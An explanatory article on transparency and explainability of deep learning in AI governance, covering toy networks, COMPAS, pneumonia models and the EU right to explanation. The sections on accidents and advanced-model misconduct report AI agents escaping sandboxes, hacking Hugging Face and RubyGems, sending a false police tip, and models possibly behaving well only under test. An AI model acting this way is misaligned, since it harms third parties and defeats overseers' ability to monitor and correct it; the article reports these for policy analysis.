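# Transparency and explainability of deep learning systems in AI governance

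## What does it mean for a deep learning system to be transparent or explainable?

Laws, technical standards and safety bodies increasingly call for artificial intelligence systems to be transparent and explainable. Roughly, a system is transparent if people can find out about it, and explainable if they can understand the reasons for what it does. Both are hard to achieve in deep learning, the technique behind systems that read X-rays, score loan applications and write text. Developers of these systems set up a large mathematical function and adjust it automatically until its outputs fit a body of examples, rather than writing the rules themselves. The resulting program often works well for reasons they cannot fully state.

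The function is a neural network, made up of simple units called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. A weight is a number that sets how much one input counts in the sum. The neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a network with many layers between input and output is called deep.

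Training sets the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 0.5, and the training data pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 3. The network outputs 1, which is too low. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, calculates how fast the squared error would fall as the weight rises, and changes the weight by some fraction of that rate. If the fraction is one tenth, the weight rises to 1.3 and the output to 2.6. A second round raises them to 1.46 and 2.92. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, over a great many examples, and nobody decides at any point what a particular weight should mean.

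### A network small enough to work by hand

*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, describes some tiny networks. One has ten weights, each either +1 or −1, and two neurons, A and B, which both replace negative totals with zero. It receives two numbers, one after the other, and must indicate which is smaller. Given 3 and then 5, it computes the following.

- After the first number, A = (+1 × 3) = 3. B = (−1 × 3) = −3, which becomes 0.
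- After the second number, A = (−1 × 3) + (+1 × 0) + (+1 × 5) = 2. B = (+1 × 3) + (−1 × 0) + (−1 × 5) = −2, which becomes 0.
- The score for the first position is (+1 × 2) + (−1 × 0) = 2. The score for the second is (−1 × 2) + (+1 × 0) = −2.

The first position has the higher score, and 3 is indeed the smaller number. Every quantity in the calculation is visible, but someone who saw only the arithmetic would struggle to say why it gives the right answer, or whether it would do so for other numbers. A little algebra shows that the network works by subtraction. After the first step, A minus B always equals the first number, so the score for the first position is always the second number minus the first. A person had to derive this explanation, because none of the ten weights contains it.

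ARC's researchers chose these tidy weights after studying a network of the same shape that had learned the task from examples. The learned weights were messier, and to explain them the researchers had to divide all possible pairs of inputs into six regions and check each one. Their explanation implied an error about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the rate they measured. They believe they more or less understand a 32-weight network that finds the second-largest of three numbers, but they failed to explain a 432-weight network that does the same for ten numbers. They could describe five of its sixteen neurons, one of which roughly tracks the largest number up to the previous step, but most of the other eleven had too many connections to work out. ARC's standard is demanding, because an explanation has to let someone deduce the network's accuracy from its weights about as efficiently as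 by testing it. A looser standard would count more networks as understood, though a network with 432 weights is still very small.

Another difficulty is that more than one explanation can fit a network perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched for every part of the network that could compute the function alone. They found 85, each with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute. This gave 45,543 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median count in networks of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced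 the number, but not to one. This matters a good deal to someone who wants to know the actual reason for a network's behaviour, though Méloux and colleagues concede that it may not matter to someone who only wants an explanation that predicts and controls that behaviour.

The networks in practical use are far larger. AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, has over 60 million weights, according to the 2016 Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* Large language models have billions. Reading AlexNet's weights at one per second would take almost two years, but size is not the main difficulty. The region-by-region check that worked for ten weights grows exponentially as networks get deeper. In large networks, a single neuron also often responds to several unrelated concepts, so even a correct description of one neuron may not give a reason for anything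 the network does. Researchers can explain parts of what such networks do, but nobody can yet explain a whole one as fully as a few lines of algebra explain the toy network.

### Three terms

An AI system is transparent to the extent that information about it (its data, design, testing, internals or decisions) is available to someone who needs it. It is explainable to the extent that someone can give reasons for its outputs in a form that a particular audience understands. It is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand how the model's internal computation produces its outputs. Publishing every weight of a large network makes it much more transparent but doesn't make it more explainable to most people.

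The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, illustrates interpretability and explainability with two examples in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025). The first is a formula that prices a house at 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a score for the postal code. A home of 100 square metres with four rooms and a postal code score of 2 comes out at 205,000. The model is interpretable because anyone can see from the formula that a fifth room would add 10,000. The second example is a deep network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, whose internal workings nobody can read in this way. A separate tool can still produce a heat map of the areas that seem to have affected the diagnosis. This is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces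 afterwards for a model that is not itself understandable. It may give a radiologist some explainability even though the model is not interpretable.

Official documents use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, acknowledges that the field's terms are inconsistent and groups everything under "explainability". In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US framework now under revision, transparency covers what happened in a system, explainability covers how it reached a decision, and interpretability covers why, including what the output means to the user. That last sense is closer to what most others call explainability. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*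 (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act uses "transparency" broadly enough to include technical documentation and whatever helps an organisation interpret a system's output. Documents that require transparency may therefore differ considerably in what they mean by it.

### What people can inspect, and who needs it

Transparency about a deep learning system can concern how it was built, the model itself or a single decision. If a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications, outsiders might ask where the training data came from, what tests the developers ran and what weaknesses they found. They might ask to see the model's structure, its weights and what goes on inside it. Or they might ask why the bank refused a particular applicant. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, makes a similar distinction between process-based explanations, which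 cover design and deployment, and outcome-based ones, which cover particular results. Being open about one of the three does not provide the others, so the bank could publish an exemplary account of its data and testing and still be unable to say why it turned a particular person down.

Different people also need different explanations. The applicant, as the affected person, wants to know whether the refusal was justified and what might change it. The loan officer, as the user, needs to judge how far to rely on the score. A regulator or auditor usually wants to see the pattern across thousands of decisions, while a developer usually wants to locate a fault. The ISO/IEC specification on explainability lists ten kinds of stakeholder, including data providers and system integrators, but most explainability provisions in laws and standards concern these four audiences.

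Suppose the bank gives all of them the same table, which shows that the network wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants under thirty and 9% of those over sixty. An auditor can use the table to investigate possible age discrimination. A refused applicant aged 62 learns that the refusal might be a mistake, but not whether it is one or how to get it corrected. If the bank instead tells the applicant that the low score was due to a missing payslip, the applicant can act on that immediately, but the auditor learns almost nothing about whether the network treats age groups differently.

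Survey evidence suggests that this mismatch is common. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra et al., 2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Of the builders, 73% had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's testing, limitations and risks. So had 68% of the policy group, but only 29% of ordinary users. Users who knew of system cards also found them less useful than builders did. The policy figure deserves some caution because the researchers recruited that group largely through their own contacts, but the gap between users and builders is large. Users' needs also varied with the situation. The share who put a statement of the system's limits among their three most useful features rose from 12% for a low-stakes query to 44% for a question about health.

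### One decision or the whole model

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the statement that 60,000 of a particular home's price comes from its postal code. A global explanation, such as the house-price formula, accounts for the model's behaviour in general. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' AI rules, gives its top mark for explainability only to rules that provide for both.

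A local explanation can be correct and still mislead anyone who generalises from it. In the toy network, neuron B is zero when the inputs are 3 and 5. Deleting it would change nothing, so an accurate explanation of that decision could leave it out. If the inputs are reversed to 5 and 3, the answer depends entirely on B, because without it both scores are zero and the network can no longer separate the two numbers. A local explanation may be enough for the refused applicant, but an auditor who collected a hundred of them would still not have a description of the model.

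### Faithful and convincing explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output, regardless of how convincing it sounds. Someone who had tested the toy network only on positive numbers might report that it selects whichever number is closer to zero. This explanation is convincing because it is simple and fits every test, but it misdescribes the mechanism, even for positive numbers. Given −4 and 1, the network scores the positions at 5 and −5 and so indicates −4, which is the smaller number but the one further from zero.

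The same thing happens in networks that nobody can work through on paper. Nautilus describes an experiment at Virginia Tech with a network that answered questions about pictures by examining one small patch at a time. It gave good answers when asked whether a window had drapes, and a natural explanation would mention the window. The researchers tracked the patches and found that the network started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it reached a bed, presumably because windows with drapes in the training pictures tended to be in bedrooms.

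Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use a legal example to show why the difference between plausible and faithful explanations matters. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. If it is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also conclude that human judgement measures only plausibility, not faithfulness. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the tool, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights had no connection to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable,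 since any explanation simplifies, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

Researchers have not settled how to measure whether an explanation reflects a network's actual reasons. They cannot observe those reasons directly in a large network, so they use indirect tests, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary from one task or model to another. The problem is more acute for language models because they easily produce fluent explanations. The text a model writes before its answer often reads like a logical derivation, yet it can omit factors that affected the answer, as *State over Tokens* (2025) documents from a range of experiments.

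Formulas, heat maps and circuit analyses come from people or tools outside the system, but a system might also explain itself. In simulation-based introspection, a system runs a model of itself on hypothetical situations to predict and explain its own behaviour. For example, a robot might try out a movement on a simulated copy of its body before making it, or a language model might work out how it would respond to a hypothetical request. Each would then report what it would do and why.

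## Why do regulators and overseers want AI decisions to be inspectable?

Regulators and safety bodies want to inspect AI decisions mainly so that people can challenge decisions about themselves, auditors can find discrimination, developers can catch errors that ordinary tests miss, investigators can work out what caused an accident, and overseers can notice when an advanced model misbehaves. A cheaper alternative is outcome testing, comparing a system's outputs with what happened without examining how the system produced them. How much explanation a regulator should demand depends largely on how well outcome testing would serve these purposes.

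### Contesting a decision

In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee, on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota. An AI system had linked her to a bank fraud. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* recounts that she was held in a Tennessee jail until October and then in a Fargo jail until 24 December, when a judge dismissed the charges.

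Someone accused because of a computer match has to know what the accusation rests on before she can answer it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, are sceptical of many demands for explainable AI, but they accept this one because nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. If the police disclose that the case began with a computer match, and what the computer matched, the accused can argue mistaken identity or show that she was in another state at the time.

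Testing a system's outcomes is no substitute for inspecting its individual decisions. Suppose a matching system names the wrong person once in 1,000 searches, and police forces run 10,000 searches. About ten people wrongly come under suspicion, and the system's high overall accuracy makes it harder for each of them to dispute the match.

The explanation can be fairly simple, though. Zerilli and colleagues reproduce a sample from research on car insurance, which lists the factors in a driver's risk score with plus and minus signs. Night trips have a strong plus, meaning they raise the predicted chance of an accident. A driver who never goes out after dark would see that the insurer had the wrong data, without needing the network's weights. But the list has to reflect what actually determined the score. If the score really depended on the driver's postcode, the driver could get the data on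 night trips corrected and still pay the higher premium.

### Detecting discrimination

Judges, probation officers and parole officers across the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS, one of the most popular programs, turns the answers to 137 questions about a person into risk scores from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the calculations secret, so outsiders can see the scores but not what produced them, much as with a neural network.

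In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica looked for racial bias in the COMPAS recidivism algorithm. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept only the scores from before a trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. The main comparison covers 7,214 defendants and treats a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

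| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. The developer, equivant, rejects the charge outright in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying on the last row, which shows that a medium or high score means roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica answered that this may satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that defendants whom the program wrongly classes as future criminals see it very differently.

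Both sides had their figures right, as an example shows. Suppose that 500 people in one group of 1,000 and 400 in another will be rearrested. A score flags 60% of those people in each group, and 60% of everyone it flags is rearrested. In the first group it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, which is 40% of the 500 who are not rearrested. In the second it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160, which is 27% of the 600 who are not rearrested. The results are equal by the developer's measure but unequal by ProPublica's, purely because the groups' rearrest rates differ. In ProPublica's data those rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With a gap that large, no realistic score can equalise all three rows of the table.

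The arrest rates are open to question. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the reporters assembled their data had raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the last row of the table but has little effect on the first two, so ProPublica's main finding stands. Zerilli and colleagues raise the deeper problem that arrest records may reflect past police discrimination as well as differences in behaviour.

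ProPublica found the disparity entirely by outcome testing, but its reporters could not find out the cause. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed that its formula includes factors such as education and whether the defendant has a job, but not how it combines them. An explanation might have shown whether one of those factors was standing in for race, which someone would need to know to fix or defend the program. Outcome testing also requires outcome data. Florida's open records supplied it in this case, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. To detect discrimination, overseers should usually test outcomes first, then use explanations to diagnose any disparities they find.

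### Finding errors that accuracy scores hide

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, even though neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, given a patient who died and one who survived, a neural network assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

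*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows why overseers want to be able to inspect AI decisions. In the project it describes, one system was less accurate than another but produced rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

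Ordinary testing would not have exposed this. Researchers measure accuracy by checking a model's predictions against records held back from training, but the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A model that rated them as low risk would have scored better than one that rated them by the danger they faced without treatment.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same rule from the same data. They could have repaired that error, for instance by removing asthma from the records, but they were more worried about similar errors they could not see. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant patients, who might also receive unusually aggressive treatment and so appear safe.

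The worry turned out to be reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable type of model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate score for each factor and for a few pairs of factors, and a doctor can view each score as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs also showed chest pain and chronic lung disease lowering the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list. Its speaker believed the old networks had learned these patterns too, and that nobody had known because the rule-based system happened not to pick them up.

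The case for interpretability is strong here because testers would have looked for errors using the same data that contained the error. A faithful post-hoc explanation could also have revealed the asthma rule, if somebody had thought to request one for an asthma patient. The remaining option was to let the model make real decisions and measure how many patients died, but Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care merely to collect better data.

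### Investigating accidents and assigning liability

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) describes this as one of several serious containment failures that developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed within a few weeks.

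The damage in such a case is visible from outside, but who should answer for it depends on the cause. An engineer may have configured the sandbox badly, the agents' instructions may have encouraged them to get around obstacles, or their training may have given them the habit. Each cause implicates different people and requires a different repair, but outcome testing can't distinguish between them. In criminal cases, a prosecutor generally has to prove both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as the online journal Just Security explains. If an agent committed the act, the case is likely to depend on what the people behind it knew or intended, and records of the agent's earlier behaviour could show whether they had any warning.

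Investigators can learn a lot from records of an agent's activity without explaining its neural network. A log of instructions, commands and network connections may be enough to show that the agent's sandbox had a hole, provided someone has kept the log. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must preserve. Investigators need an explanation when the log shows what an agent did but not why. Whether a court needs one also depends on the liability rule. If developers had to pay for any damage their agents caused, regardless of fault, a court would only have to establish that the agent caused the damage. The developer would still need to know why it happened to prevent a repetition.

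### Catching misconduct by advanced models

An AI agent can do harm by pursuing its task in ways that its developers would have forbidden. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warned that agents would become increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if a person performed them. By November 2026 there were several examples. In *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal site Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) list the Hugging Face break-in, an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, and an incident in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. They argue that AI systems undermine accountability if nobody can monitor them, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their models in exchange for greater capability.

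Inspection can give overseers early warning of a problem. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that overseers can read a model's written reasoning before it acts and step in if the reasoning expresses a worrying intention. This only works if the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

Outcome testing is weakest for this purpose. A test covers only the situations the testers thought of, and a model that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests. The test itself may also do damage. O'Keefe and Winter report that Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's testing environment and hacked several businesses. Even real-world outcomes can go unnoticed for a long time. RubyGems was attacked in May, and independent researchers identified OpenAI's agents as the source only months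 later.

Overseers need to be able to monitor the model, which does not require a complete explanation of it. Ordinary evidence, such as a record of outgoing connections, might have exposed some of these attacks while they were still going on. The incidents are good evidence that misconduct happens, but weaker evidence that reading the agents' reasoning would have prevented it, since that depends on whether anyone was watching and had the power to intervene.

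### Are machines being held to an unfair standard?

In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues consider the requirement a double standard because human decision-makers could not meet it.

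Regulators and overseers have plenty of evidence about how people make decisions. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant over a scruffy one based on the first few seconds. Judges seem to be about as susceptible to prejudicial publicity as jurors, and a judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search the precedents for a way to justify it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's assessment of a witness's credibility. People may demand more of machines partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions. In research reported by Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this mistaken belief is why people object to opaque algorithms.

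Zerilli and colleagues still want AI decisions to be explained, but in everyday terms. Saying that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her choice better than a description of her neurons would. Similarly, an applicant should be told which factors counted and how heavily, without a description of the network's inner workings. They also think the standard should depend on the stakes of a decision and not on who or what makes it. Some object that one algorithm can affect millions of people, but they reply that a supreme court can as well. They accept, however, that if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, it would probably be right to hold them to that higher level.

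Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles the matter. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and vary little from person to person, so their failures are familiar and fairly predictable. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in new ways, or pursue a goal with an indifference to human welfare that no human official would show. A plausible after-the-fact explanation could make matters worse by hiding such a process. Hill is perhaps too generous in calling human opacity safe, but the point about unfamiliar errors is good. The pneumonia models illustrate it, since a doctor would be unlikely to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

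Everyday explanations, which cite beliefs and desires, are also of little use when a machine malfunctions. An engineer needs to know which part failed, just as a doctor treating a stroke needs to know which part of the brain is damaged. Regulators can also ask more of machines than of people partly because machines are easier to examine. An auditor can run the same loan application through a network a thousand times, changing one detail each time, but can't do that to a loan officer, who also has a right to privacy.

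So the charge of a double standard is persuasive for routine decisions that someone may want to contest, where the kind of reasons a good official would give should normally be enough. It is much less persuasive when the purpose is to find hidden errors or catch misconduct, because the system's stated reasons must then be checked too.

### Does proven accuracy matter more in medicine?

Medicine relies on many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Some critics conclude that a hospital should judge a system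 by how well it performs in careful trials for one specific task, and should not turn down a more accurate system because it is harder to understand. Others have gone further and called a preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice", since less accurate diagnoses lead to deaths.

The same critics can argue that the networks in the pneumonia case correctly predicted who would die given the care that hospitals then provided. The mistake would have been to use those predictions to decide who needed care, and anyone who asked how the hospitals had treated the patients in the records could have seen this without inspecting a network. That is true, but it is easier to know which question to ask in hindsight. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the asthma rule. The same problem with chest pain and heart disease then went unnoticed for about twenty years, until a readable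 model showed it.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the "lethal prejudice" charge on practical grounds, arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box and that designers have reason to take this into account. Even an excellent diagnostic tool doesn't help patients if their doctors ignore it. The loss of accuracy may also be smaller than critics suppose. On the measure that gave the old networks 86%, Caruana and colleagues' readable model scored 85.8% on a different set of records, slightly ahead of the less readable methods they compared it with. However, those records consisted of 46 facts about each patient, and a readable model might not do as well with raw X-ray images.

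A regulator could reasonably approve an opaque diagnostic tool if trials had tested it on its intended task, with the kind of patients it would be used on, and against the care they would otherwise receive. The argument for inspection is stronger when such trials would be dangerous, or when hospitals want to use a prediction to change the care on which it was based.

### Who has to do the inspecting?

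A right to an explanation only helps people who discover that an algorithm was involved, request the explanation, understand it and find some way to act on it. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, point out that individual rights in privacy law have historically placed unreasonable burdens on ordinary people. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive the appearance of a remedy but little real help. In a companion article, *Slave to the Algorithm*, they fear that the search for such a right in EU data protection law may be a distraction at best.

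The COMPAS dispute supports Edwards and Veale's argument where discrimination is concerned. No defendant could have discovered the pattern from a single score, even with a good explanation. A news organisation found it by analysing thousands of records obtained under a public records law. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but pay more attention to other measures, including impact assessments, judicial review, and agencies that act on users' behalf. Such an agency would still need access to test results, logs or the model itself, so their argument is compatible with requiring inspectable systems. It does suggest that lawmakers should focus less on what each applicant receives and more on what an expert can examine on behalf of all applicants. Lipps's case is the exception, because only she, as the accused, could say where she had been.

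### Gaming, trade secrets and privacy

Inspection also has drawbacks for those inspected. De Laat's 2018 article *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several objections to full transparency. Publishing training data can expose the people in it, publishing a model can take away a company's competitive edge, and people who know how a system works may game it.

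The harm from gaming depends on what the system measures. Suppose the car insurer reveals that drivers get the cheapest rate if they do no more than 10% of their driving at night. If night driving causes accidents, drivers who respond by staying home after dark become safer, and the insurer loses nothing. But if night driving is only correlated with some other dangerous habit, they get the cheaper rate without becoming safer, and the score gradually stops predicting accidents. Secrecy is easier to defend in the second case, though it also hides from drivers that they are paying more for something that doesn't itself cause accidents.

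De Laat favours giving full access to oversight bodies alone, and normally not to the public. This would have let a regulator see how Northpointe combined education and employment without revealing the formula to its competitors. It would serve most purposes of inspection, since auditors, accident investigators and safety bodies can all use confidential information. But it does not help someone who needs to be told the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. Those reasons can be specific to her case and reveal much less than the whole model would, although courts may still have to decide how far a company can withhold them as trade secrets.

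## What explanation does the law give a person affected by an automated decision?

In the European Union, a person refused credit by an algorithm can require the company behind the decision to explain, in terms she can understand, how it used her data. The EU's highest court settled this in February 2025, after scholars had disagreed for years about whether the right existed. A newer right in the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part, but it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

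### What the GDPR provides

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations in the EU handle personal data since May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention a right to an explanation.

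Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people, without being asked, that it makes decisions of this kind, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the data came from the person herself, and Article 14 when it came from somewhere else. Article 15 entitles her to ask for the same information at any time, including after a decision.

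The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71 of the GDPR. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which the legislators give their reasons. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Recital 71 lists the safeguards that should accompany an automated decision, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

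### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016, two years before these provisions took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in a paper that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that someone could ask, for instance, whether a model was less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant.

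Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. The European Parliament had wanted the binding text to include a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but the final law mentioned one only in a recital. Wachter and her colleagues distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision, and they took "the logic involved" to mean only the first. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to provide the information when it obtains the data, or soon afterwards, and at that point there is usually no decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences", so they read it the same way. On their view, a rejected loan applicant could find out roughly how the lender's scoring worked, but not why the lender had rejected her.

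Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later that year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it is meaningful to the person who receives it, and that the test should be whether it helps her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted the distinction between the system and the decision. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, someone who fully understood the program and knew her own data could work out why it had refused her.

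Wachter and her colleagues were right that recital 71 could not create a right on its own. Their argument about Article 15 was weaker, because a person can make a request under that article after the decision, and it would be odd to have a right to contest a decision without a right to know what it was based on.

### SCHUFA and the problem of the middleman

Credit agencies posed a further difficulty, because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that acts on it. In *SCHUFA Holding*, a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it held on her, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

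In December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit agency such as SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions merely because a lender issues the refusal. If the court had held that only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22, and the lender probably could not have told her how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

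### The ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU settled the scholars' dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused to conclude or extend a contract of 10 euros a month with a woman known in the case as CK. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more. An Austrian court ruled against it in October 2019. The agency had told CK her score and that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, but the court found that this was not enough for her to understand how it had reached the score.

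After winning, CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, to make the agency comply. The city refused, saying the agency had already met its obligation, although the agency had provided nothing further since losing the case. CK then sued the city in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to help it determine exactly what the agency had to provide.

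The expert thought the woman affected by the decision should receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this information, the expert thought the agency should also give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

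According to the information the agency had given CK, including her score, her credit standing was very good. The assessment the phone operator relied on evidently showed the opposite. The explanation she had received therefore appeared to be false as well as vague, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to information that would let her verify it.

### What the court decided

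The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ across the EU's languages. The Dutch version of the GDPR uses a word that means "useful" and the Romanian version one that means "relevant", while the English and German words can suggest either that the information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The court treated these senses as complementary, so the information has to be useful and relevant as well as intelligible.

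The judges then reasoned that, when a decision is fully automated, the right's main purpose is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. Selbst and Powles had made a similar argument. The judges also used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, and concluded that the article provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

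Under paragraph 58 of the judgment, the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. An account that sounds reasonable but describes a different calculation does not comply, and CK apparently received such an account. The CJEU said that the agency must explain how it obtained the actual profiling result and why that result differed from the one it had given CK.

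The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Under paragraph 59, a company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is intelligible enough. It does not always have to disclose the whole algorithm. Under paragraph 61, the company cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used.

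These requirements are hard to meet together when the system is a neural network, because a faithful account of the whole computation would be unreadable, and simplifying it may make it unfaithful. Paragraph 62 suggests that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation for a neural network by running the network again with altered data, without interpreting its weights.

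### How much a counterfactual tells the applicant

Suppose a credit agency awards up to 10 points each for an applicant's age, time at her address and district, and passes anyone with at least 15. An applicant who gets 8, 5 and 1 has 14 points and fails. Telling her that the three factors have equal weight, as Dun & Bradstreet told CK, would be true but would not help her see why she failed.

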